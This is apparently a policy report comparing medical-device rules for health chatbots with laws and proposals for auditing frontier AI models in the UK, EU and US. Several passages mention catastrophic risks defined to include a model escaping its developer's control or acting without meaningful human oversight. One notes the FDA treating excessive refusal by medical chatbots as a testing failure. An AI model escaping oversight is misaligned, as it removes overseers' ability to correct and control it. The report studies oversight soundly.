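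One of the two products the delegates considered was TORTUS, which listens to consultations and turns them into clinical notes and letters. Its maker has declared it a class I device, so no approved body has had to examine it. It is hard to decide when a tool that organises a doctor's notes starts to influence the diagnosis. The delegates thought such influence would probably move TORTUS out of class I, but they had no precise threshold for it.

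The MHRA has since clarified part of this. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the agency's guidance excludes products from device regulation if they are intended solely to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. A note-taking tool can therefore be unregulated or in class I, depending on what else its maker says it does. In either case, a summary that omits a patient's allergy is dangerous, an example the workshop's delegates also gave. They worried too that clinicians would stop checking the notes as the tool proved accurate. Clinicians' checks justify the light regulation, so the exemption could become less safe as the software improves.

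The other product was Nu, a language-model health coach from the digital healthcare company Numan. Numan presents Nu as a wellness tool, not a medical device, but was planning to have it explain users' blood test results. The delegates thought Nu would come close to being a medical device once it interpreted an individual's medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or claimed to do so. If regulators took that view, a general chatbot that reads a user's medical records would be hard to distinguish from Nu with the new feature, regardless of its developer's disclaimer.

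The delegates were less consistent about wording. They thought that a chatbot telling someone "You have this disease" would probably be a device, and that a disclaimer such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" should not change this, because classification should depend on the product's function and risks. But they did not think that "You may have this disease" suggested the chatbot was a device, because it leaves the decision to the user. The MHRA's existing guidance is stricter, since an indicative diagnosis may be enough to make software a device when lay people use it. Hedging every sentence is also much like adding a disclaimer, and a developer can hedge any answer without changing its effect on a worried user. The delegates were unsure whether telling a user they are anaemic differs from telling them they have low iron.

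The delegates also identified a problem of competition. If a maker keeps a regulated product within its tested uses by blocking other questions, users may take those questions to a general-purpose chatbot that does not block them. The delegates proposed that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. This would protect patients, but it would also protect the market for regulated products, which some of those present sell. For products just outside the regulatory boundary, they suggested a lighter system that would keep regulators aware of them, and "Disqualification Statements" in which makers would explain why their product is not a device. These statements would be another form of developer attestation, which the MHRA could not enforce.

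### The National Commission's recommendations

On 10 September 2026, seven months after the workshop, an independent advisory group hosted by the MHRA published its plan for a new British system for regulating AI in healthcare (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, 2026). The group had heard from more than 12,000 clinicians and patients (Robinson, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, 2026). In the consultation research, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards.

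HTN reports that the commission found makers had declared many of their own AI products class I, which left regulators and others with a limited understanding of the risks and benefits to patients. The commission concluded that some of these products might need more oversight than self-registration before anyone uses them. It recommended a classification system that accounts for clinical risk and for changes over a product's life, addresses the "known limitations" of self-declared class I, and treats low-risk devices proportionately.

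That would not affect a product whose maker says it is not a medical device. The relevant recommendation for general-purpose chatbots is to update the definition of a medical device to make clearer when software and AI products fall under the rules. A clearer definition could include chatbots or confirm that they are excluded. The maker of a wellness app would benefit from certainty either way, but a user with chest pain would benefit only if the definition covered the advice they received.

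The commission also wanted more frequent reports on how AI devices perform, better ways to report problems, and fines for manufacturers that break the rules. It recommended a staged route to market, in which selected healthcare providers use a product under extra controls while its maker gathers evidence for full authorisation. These measures suit software that a hospital buys and supervises, but someone who asks a chatbot about a rash at home has no healthcare provider to carry out the controls.

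MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) announced on 6 October that the government accepted all 44 recommendations. The agency was due to publish draft guidance by December on how makers should manage changes to AI devices, and the government plans a full timetable by spring 2027, according to Robinson. Until the law changes, the developer's stated purpose for a chatbot determines whether it is a medical device in Britain.

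### The American grid

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper about products built on language models and similar systems. The agency stressed that the paper was neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

The FDA suggests judging the risk of a software function by how independently it acts and how serious it would be to rely on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving neutral information, through telling the user what to do, to taking action itself. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, even though the software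 only provides information.

Several details would close loopholes that have appeared in the European and British rules. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction count as less directive. Advice to patients could rank as riskier because patients are less able to check it. Assessors would examine whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can end up telling the user what to do. They would also count unnecessary trips to the emergency department as harm, so a chatbot could not earn a good rating by sending everyone there.

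All of this applies only after a product has qualified as a device. As the law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA did not explain which generative AI functions are devices, or for which ones it would choose not to enforce its rules. It already chooses not to enforce them for apps that use a symptom checklist to advise people when to see a doctor, yet it ranks some of that advice as high-risk in its new grid. The FDA can hold both positions only because its discussion paper has no legal effect.

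The FDA also said that the device maker must evaluate the finished product, and that evaluating the underlying model is no substitute. Model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about a model, which device makers could refer to in their applications. But according to Innolitics, the agency acknowledged that developers have limited incentive to disclose it. A developer that sells its own chatbot without a medical claim would not need to take part.

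Very few products have gone through the American system so far. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which talks to patients through a language model but follows a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, wrote after the discussion paper appeared that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Both reports can be true if UpDoc was cleared but not yet on sale, or if MedTech Dive did not count a product whose decisions come from a fixed protocol. Either way, the public has been using general chatbots for medical questions far more than any product the FDA has examined.

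The FDA's paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include model developers and device makers, supported the two dimensions in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but asked the FDA not to use the word "device" for functions outside the legal definition. Its members could accept a strict grid fairly easily if their most widely used products never had to be placed on it.

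### The EU's position

In the EU, whether software counts as a medical device still depends on the purpose its maker states. According to the preamble to the Medical Device Regulation, software for general purposes is not a medical device, even when people use it in a healthcare setting. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old directive in 2012. Brain Products had tried to stop its competitor BioSemi from selling a system for recording brain activity that wasn't certified as a medical device. The court held that a product for investigating a process in the human body is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose.

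A developer can still bring a chatbot under the Regulation by advertising, for instance, that it can interpret X-rays, because promotional material is part of the evidence of intended purpose. The AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, but only for systems intended for it. A developer may therefore avoid both laws by disclaiming medical uses.

EU device law considers foreseeable use only after a product qualifies as a device. Its maker must then assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as those of its intended purpose. The start-up with the chest-pain app must consider what happens if someone uses it for a stroke. The chatbot's developer can be certain that people will ask about strokes, but it has no such duty under device law because it never claimed that the chatbot was for chest pain.

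### Stated purpose or foreseeable use?

A maker knows its own stated purpose before it sells a product, so it can work out which rules apply and test the product for a limited set of uses. Foreseeable uses are much less certain. People look up symptoms in search engines and encyclopaedias, but hardly anyone wants a notified body to certify these. If every product with a predictable medical use counted as a device, developers might block all health questions, which would also deprive people of good answers. The FDA suggests counting excessive refusal as a failure when testing medical chatbots.

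A chatbot is only partly comparable to an encyclopaedia, which gives every reader the same article. The chatbot asks about one person's symptoms and tells that person what to do. The EU already distinguishes medical software from reference works by whether the software evaluates an individual's data in order to influence their care. A chatbot's developer can also study how people use it and change its answers, which a publisher cannot do once a reader has the book.

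The FDA's paper partly answers another argument for relying on stated purpose, that nobody could assess a product with unlimited uses. Its approach is modelled on how doctors qualify, which is by showing knowledge and judgment on a sample of cases and then practising under supervision. The FDA suggests assessing devices with open-ended inputs the same way, starting with large sets of test cases and moving on to trained actors or real patients where the risk justifies it. An assessor could apply those tests to a general chatbot's medical answers without assessing its other uses. The boundary would be hard to enforce, however, because the same model produces both medical and non-medical answers, and a single conversation can move from one to the other.

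More seriously, judging software by its stated purpose rewards makers for claiming less. The British rules already give a symptom checker's maker a reason not to name conditions. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can go further and disclaim any medical purpose, even though its product regularly names conditions. A company that admits its product has a medical purpose then pays for clinical evidence and an assessment, and competes with a free chatbot that has neither. The tests of ChatGPT Health and the older models found errors serious enough that a maker with a stated medical purpose would have to address them. Those tests did not compare general chatbots with regulated products, so they do not establish that the chatbots are worse.

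Foreseeable use is a better basis for classifying a chatbot than the developer's stated purpose when the developer knows that people rely on the product for medical decisions and has designed features for them, such as a connection to their medical records. The developer's conduct is then better evidence of the product's purpose than its disclaimer. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot that occasionally answers a health question in the course of other work. A regulator could distinguish the two cases by looking at the features a developer builds, how it promotes them and its usage data, but the regulator would need the power to demand that data from a company that says it does not make medical devices.

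## Who checks frontier models today, and what do they check?

The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can stay outside medical device law by disclaiming medical uses, but newer laws apply to the model itself. Since 2025, the EU, California, New York and Illinois have placed duties on the developers of frontier models. Under most of these duties, developers assess their own work. Where the laws involve outsiders, some check the company and others test the model, and a good result on one check is weak evidence about the other.

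### Audits, evaluations and conformity assessments

A compliance audit checks whether a developer complies with the law or with its own safety framework, which is its published document on how it will identify and limit severe risks from its models. The auditor works mostly from records and interviews. A model evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, so the evaluator needs access to the model. In a conformity assessment, someone compares a product with requirements that its maker did not write and decides whether the product meets them.

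Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, and to add safeguards before release if a model could give a novice significant help. An auditor would ask whether the developer ran the test, who reviewed the result and whether the safeguards were in place on time. An evaluator would try to get the model to give that help. A conformity assessment would need a legal limit on how much help a model may give, and the assessor would check the model against it.

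| | What the assessor examines | What the assessor compares it with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | The developer's records, staff and procedures | The law and the developer's own framework | A report on whether the developer complied |
| Model evaluation | The model's abilities and behaviour | A benchmark, a threshold or another model, if anything | A measurement |
| Conformity assessment | The product and the evidence for it | Requirements set by law | A declaration or certificate, or a refusal |

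A developer can fully follow a weak framework and still release a dangerous model, in which case its auditor would have nothing to report. An evaluator would pass a harmless model even if its developer had carelessly skipped every step in the framework, although that carelessness could matter a great deal for the developer's next model.

A notified body does part of each job for a medical device and can refuse to issue a certificate. No law on frontier models in the EU or the United States gives an outside assessor all of those functions.

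One reason is that the tests are immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in other expertise. But it also says that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remains "notoriously difficult", and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most. Legislators would have trouble setting a legal limit on something nobody can measure well, and an audit of procedures avoids that problem.

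### Stand-alone AI systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, but mostly without outside assessors. Notified bodies generally check AI only in products that already need their assessment, such as many medical devices. The Act lists eight high-risk areas for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and Article 43 prescribes "internal control" in seven of them. These seven include employment, education, law enforcement and essential services, which include emergency triage.

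Internal control closely resembles the class I route for medical devices. The provider checks that its quality management system complies, compares the technical file with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and post-sale monitoring match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark.

The eighth area is biometrics, which covers products such as facial recognition. A provider of these products needs a notified body unless it has applied harmonised standards in full, in which case it can choose internal control instead.

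According to the Act's preamble, legislators limited third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but the risks of these AI systems were of a different nature. The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to any of the other seven areas through a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block. Before doing so, the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

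This would amount to upclassification under criteria written in advance, a test that Rule 11 did not include. But the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems do not apply until December 2027, so it will be some time before anyone can judge how well internal control works.

### Duties for models with systemic risk

The AI Act does not require a conformity assessment for general-purpose models. It instead places duties directly on their developers, and these are heavier if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, and may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

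The main duty relevant here is in Article 55, which requires developers to evaluate the model using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. These include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The article does not specify who must do the testing. The preamble refers to internal or independent external testing "as appropriate", so a developer could do all of it in-house. The Act also does not define what result would count as a failure.

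The Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable damage to public health that could spread at scale, so bad medical advice from a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might count, even though the chatbot is not a medical device. The American state laws described below would not cover such advice.

### The Code of Practice

The Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, which independent experts wrote after consulting developers and others. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Developers who don't sign have to show compliance another way.

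The safety and security chapter goes further than the Act on outside testing. Besides running its own tests, a signatory must have adequately qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. There are two exceptions:

- The developer can skip external evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already gone through the Code's risk assessment or was on the market before the Code, provided that the developer knows enough about the reference model to compare them.
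- The developer can go ahead without external evaluators if it looked for them early and could not find any who were qualified. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for similar models makes sense for small updates. It should rarely cover a frontier model, since a developer usually releases one because it can do more than the last. But the developer makes the comparison itself. The other exception depends on the supply of evaluators, which depends partly on how much access, time and money developers offer them.

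Signatories also promise to proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable under criteria they set themselves. External evaluators supply evidence for that decision but cannot veto it. In medical device terms, the Code adds independent testing, but developers still certify their own models.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the AI Act.

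### The AI Office's own powers

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on them since 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents from a developer, and it can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. An alert from the Act's scientific panel of outside experts can prompt a systemic-risk investigation.

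The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict access to the model, or withdraw it from the market. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Office has stronger powers over frontier models than any American state, but they resemble market surveillance more than certification, because a developer does not need the Office's permission to release a model. The Office must find a reason to investigate a model, as national authorities must with class I medical devices. However, it has far fewer products to watch, and developers that signed the Code must send it a report on each model's risks.

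### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the first American state law on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 29 September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state. They are also barred from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

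SB 53 requires developers to describe their use of outside assessors, but it does not require them to use any. A developer's framework must explain how the company uses third parties to assess risks, and the report released with each new model must state how much third-party evaluators were involved.

New York nearly required large AI developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their safety protocols, and to publish the auditor's report with redactions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described these requirements as part of the law in December 2025. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE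 Act)* (2026) reports that the amendments replaced much of the text with language from California's law.

New York dropped the audit requirement when it amended the RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the New York and California laws now require identical frameworks and reports and use the same definition of catastrophic risk. But New York also has a new oversight office that can make rules, and it requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

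Akerman, another law firm, notes that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. Both laws let the state penalize a developer that makes false statements or violates its framework. But an official who suspects that a company skipped a test would need a whistleblower, an incident or an investigation to confirm it.

### What an Illinois audit covers

Illinois has enacted an audit requirement for frontier AI that has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026.

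The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds as California, 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Operations used for later fine-tuning count towards the total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. A developer that meets both thresholds must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets them, whichever is later.

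Illinois requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but must not make the payment depend on the findings. Illinois does not license or designate auditors, so the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor is competent. Medical device makers in the EU also choose and pay their assessor, but they must choose a body that a member state has approved.

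The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention access to the model. An auditor might argue that testing the model is necessary to check a claim in the framework, but the developer could answer that records are enough because the audit concerns the developer's compliance.

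The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Section 10 requires the developer to publish a framework, to comply with it, to report on new models and on risks from its internal use of models, and not to mislead anyone about these things. Section 15 separately requires the developer to report critical safety incidents. An auditor may still look at how the developer handles incidents, because the framework has to cover that, but the Act does not clearly require the auditor to check that the developer reported them.

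The framework must address ten topics, such as how the developer secures its unreleased models against theft and what thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The Act does not set those thresholds. In the biological weapons example, an auditor could report that the company never ran the test it had promised, but could not fault the company for promising too little. The developer can change its framework during the year if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If a company loosened a threshold shortly before a release, the auditor would presumably hold it to the looser one.

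The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the auditor's methods. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must generally explain what kind of information it removed and why.

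Even the state may not see the full report. The developer sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, and if they ask for access, the Act grants it "with redactions". Another section exempts unredacted reports the agencies hold from freedom of information requests, which suggests that legislators expected the state to have some. The two provisions are hard to reconcile, and the Attorney General may need to go to court to get the full report.

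### The consequences of a bad audit

A critical audit report does not stop an Illinois developer from releasing a model. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if a developer fails to get an audit or violates its own framework, so an audit report that finds violations could become evidence. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies. The corresponding EU maximum is at least 3% of annual revenue.

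Publicity may matter more than the fine. Customers, investors and courts hearing other lawsuits could use a signed statement that a company did not follow its safety procedures. How much they learn depends on how heavily the developer redacts the report.

Illinois sets one condition for developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state: from January 2027, large developers must have a current disclosure statement on file, giving the company's name, address, owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. As with registering a class I medical device in Britain, the authorities learn who is responsible for the product but not whether it is safe.

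The Act also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. If a chatbot told a thousand people having heart attacks to wait until Monday to see a doctor, the Act would not cover it, because each case would be a separate incident and none would be of a listed type.

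Illinois requires developers to let an outsider check their conduct but allows them to test their models alone, while the EU's Code usually requires signatories to let outsiders test their models but does not require an outside audit of whether they follow their frameworks. A company that operates in both places could face both checks, done by different people under different rules.

### California's rules for auditors

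California is preparing to regulate auditors before requiring anyone to use them. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills on outside assessment, which CIO Dive summarised.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text of a California law that requires a state agency to develop criteria, by January 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations", which have shown that they can assess the risks of AI systems and models. The criteria must cover technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under assessment. The agency must also have procedures for suspending or ending a designation. But the law expressly does not require developers to engage one of these organizations or undergo an audit to operate in California.

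The other bill, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law, according to CalMatters.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have been much closer to the system for medical devices. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications, and to withdraw certificates from any that no longer met the requirements. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise.

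Certification would have remained optional, with legal protection as the incentive to seek it. That protection would have given developers a reason to look for the easiest certifier and made it harder for injured people to prove their case. Under the final law, a court may consider that a developer had an audit, but the audit does not decide the case, so developers have less reason to pay for one.

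### State bills under discussion

Another California proposal, the Assure Act, would make outside scrutiny compulsory. Lawmakers introduced it in December 2026. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that it would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development. State officials could halt a model's training in an emergency, according to *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

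An auditor who works inside the company could notice a problem before release, whereas an annual audit might come months afterwards. The power to halt training would be an even stronger safeguard, since some of the risks these laws cover, such as a model escaping its developer's control, could arise before any customer uses the model. But the bill is not yet law, and in 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, another demanding bill, which would have required annual independent audits. In September 2026, after alarming incidents involving AI, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revive parts of SB 1047, as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported.

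*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists Massachusetts S. 2630 and Michigan H.B. 4668 among the state bills that, like California's law, centre on a published safety framework. Virginia has only ordered a study of verification organisations, after legislators dropped a plan to license them.

### Proposals in Congress

The federal government already tests some models, but developers can decline. These tests are model evaluations in the sense used above. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A White House order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for certain developers to share models with the government before release for national security and cybersecurity assessments.

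The most detailed plan for compulsory outside assessment is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released as a discussion draft in June 2026. Large developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation within a year of enactment and every six months after that. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes the draft in detail.

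The assessor would check whether the developer had complied, as in Illinois, and judge whether the developer's measures were adequate for catastrophic risks. In the biological weapons example, this assessor could report that the company had kept its promises but that they were too weak. The draft does not set a legal limit on how dangerous a model may be, so the assessor would largely decide what counts as adequate. Still, this role is the closest to a notified body's in any of the American proposals.

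The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could order extra audits, for instance after a critical incident or a major change to a model. Assessors might also have to revise a favourable report if a model showed unexpected abilities. Notified bodies visit medical device manufacturers every year for a similar purpose, but yearly visits would be too infrequent for frontier models because developers release new versions every few months.

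Penalties would reach $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, and federal or state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction. A court might therefore stop a developer from offering a model while the developer was breaking the law, though an unfavourable report alone would not.

The draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to most affect the California, New York and Illinois laws. If Congress passed the draft before January 2028, the Illinois audit might never take place. The federal audit would be more demanding, but developers would have a year before the first one was due.

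In July 2026, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill taken from the larger draft. It includes the audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). As of 17 September, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of the eleven, apparently the FRONTIER Act, would require outside audits of advanced AI developers.

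Anthropic has written an alternative bill, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, after the company had been circulating it in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) explained that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. That could be very hard to show for an unreleased model, since the danger might become imminent only once people were using it. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording because it was "not precise enough".

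### Can a failed assessment stop a release?

The table compares the laws in force or due to take effect with the proposals. For medical software in class IIa or above, the answer in the last column would be yes, because the maker cannot sell it without a notified body's certificate.

| Law or proposal | Who assesses | What they assess | When | Can a failed assessment stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
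| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | The provider; a notified body for some biometric systems | The system, against the Act's requirements | Before sale, from December 2027 | Yes, but in most cases the provider is the one who decides |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The developer; the AI Office if it chooses | The model and its risks | Throughout the model's life | No approval needed, but the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
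| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The developer and, with exceptions, independent evaluators | The model, for each systemic risk | Before release and after major changes | Only if the developer finds the risk unacceptable |
| California SB 53 | The developer | Catastrophic risks, under its own framework | Since January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | The same | From January 2027 | No |
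| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | The developer's compliance | Yearly from January 2028 | No |
| California SB 813 | A designated organisation, if the developer wants one | Risks of a system or model | After the state sets criteria, due by January 2028 | No |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | A licensed organisation | Compliance, and whether safeguards are adequate | Within a year, then every six months | Only if a court grants an injunction |
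| California Assure Act (bill) | Auditors placed in the company | The company's safety | Not in force | The state could halt training in an emergency |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators without a licence | Frontier models | Not introduced | Only if a court finds an imminent catastrophic risk |

In every row of the table where an outsider must help assess a frontier model or its developer, the developer still decides whether to release the model unless a public authority or a court intervenes. The EU's notified bodies can refuse to certify biometric systems, but those systems are products with a stated purpose.

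Private assessors should arguably not make that decision. If a firm hired by the developer could block a release worth billions, the developer would have a strong reason to hire a lenient one, and a nervous assessor might reject any model it could not fully understand. A regulator is at least accountable to the public for such a choice. These are reasons to give a public authority the power to block a release, which no state law enacted so far does.

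### Developers and trade groups

The largest developers have mostly accepted duties to publish and report. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared framework as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". A company that already publishes a safety framework gives up little by supporting a law that requires one, and it gains if a single set of rules replaces many. The support may be sincere, but it is weak evidence that these companies would accept an assessor with the power to refuse approval.

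*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers. By contrast, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that a safety group complained the federal draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

The California Chamber of Commerce objected to AB 1405 at a committee hearing, according to Citizen Portal's summary. The Chamber's representative called the bill "premature" because AI auditing had no objective standards and no professional framework for judging auditors. She warned that a register without standards would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust". Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition urged the committee to pass the bill. He compared AI audits with audits of financial statements, which he said businesses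 would not work without.

The comparison with financial auditors supports the Chamber's case as much as Ellerveld's, because financial auditors work to detailed accounting rules that the companies they audit did not write. AB 1405 does not require developers to be audited, so California has time to develop such standards before much depends on them. Illinois has less time, because its auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" from January 2028, the same month California's criteria for choosing qualified assessors are due.

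## Where have developers' own statements about their models fallen short?

Most laws on frontier models depend on what developers say about their own work. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California's SB 53 relies on developers to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence because they have much of the technical expertise, while public bodies check their claims. So far, journalists, researchers and campaigners have done much of the checking.

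Suppose again that a developer promises to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, and to publish the result before release. The promise could fail in several ways, some much easier for outsiders to notice than others.

| Type of failure | What the developer does | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing disclosure | Runs the test but publishes the result late or never | Looking for the report |
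| Changed commitment | Withdraws the promise before the next model | Comparing the old and new frameworks |
| Broken commitment | Keeps the promise on paper but skips the test | Internal records or a whistleblower |
| Misleading result | Runs several tests and publishes the most reassuring one | Records of every test |
| Honest mistake | Runs and reports the test properly, but the test misses the danger | A better test or an incident |

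### Missing and late reports

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for company documents showing that each had been met. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple lowest with 13%.

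The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. They averaged 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of the 11 largely do not develop their own models, so the commitment may not have suited them.

These figures measure public disclosure rather than compliance. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate document, but the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A company with excellent but confidential security would score zero. Apple had also signed only five months before the cut-off. On the other hand, the scores could be too generous, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed about themselves and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company could therefore earn a point for adequately describing a practice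 that it followed poorly.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is a clearer case, because the company had promised a specific kind of disclosure. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other developers agreed to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks of their models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model. Google published a six-page card three weeks later, and one governance expert called it "meager", according to Fortune (2025).

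The first card did not mention external testing. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline published by the campaign group PauseAI, records that Google added a reference to "third party external testers" on 28 April but did not name them. Fortune (2025) had earlier reported that Google had not answered direct questions about whether it had given the model to American or British government evaluators. Google later told Time magazine that Britain's AI Security Institute had received the model only after its release.

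British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Google replied that the model had been tested before release, and nothing in the public record contradicts this. The company also described the early versions as experimental or a preview. That label may explain why the paperwork was unfinished, but it didn't change the risk, because anyone could use the model. For three weeks the public had to take Google's word that the tests had taken place, without seeing any account of the results.

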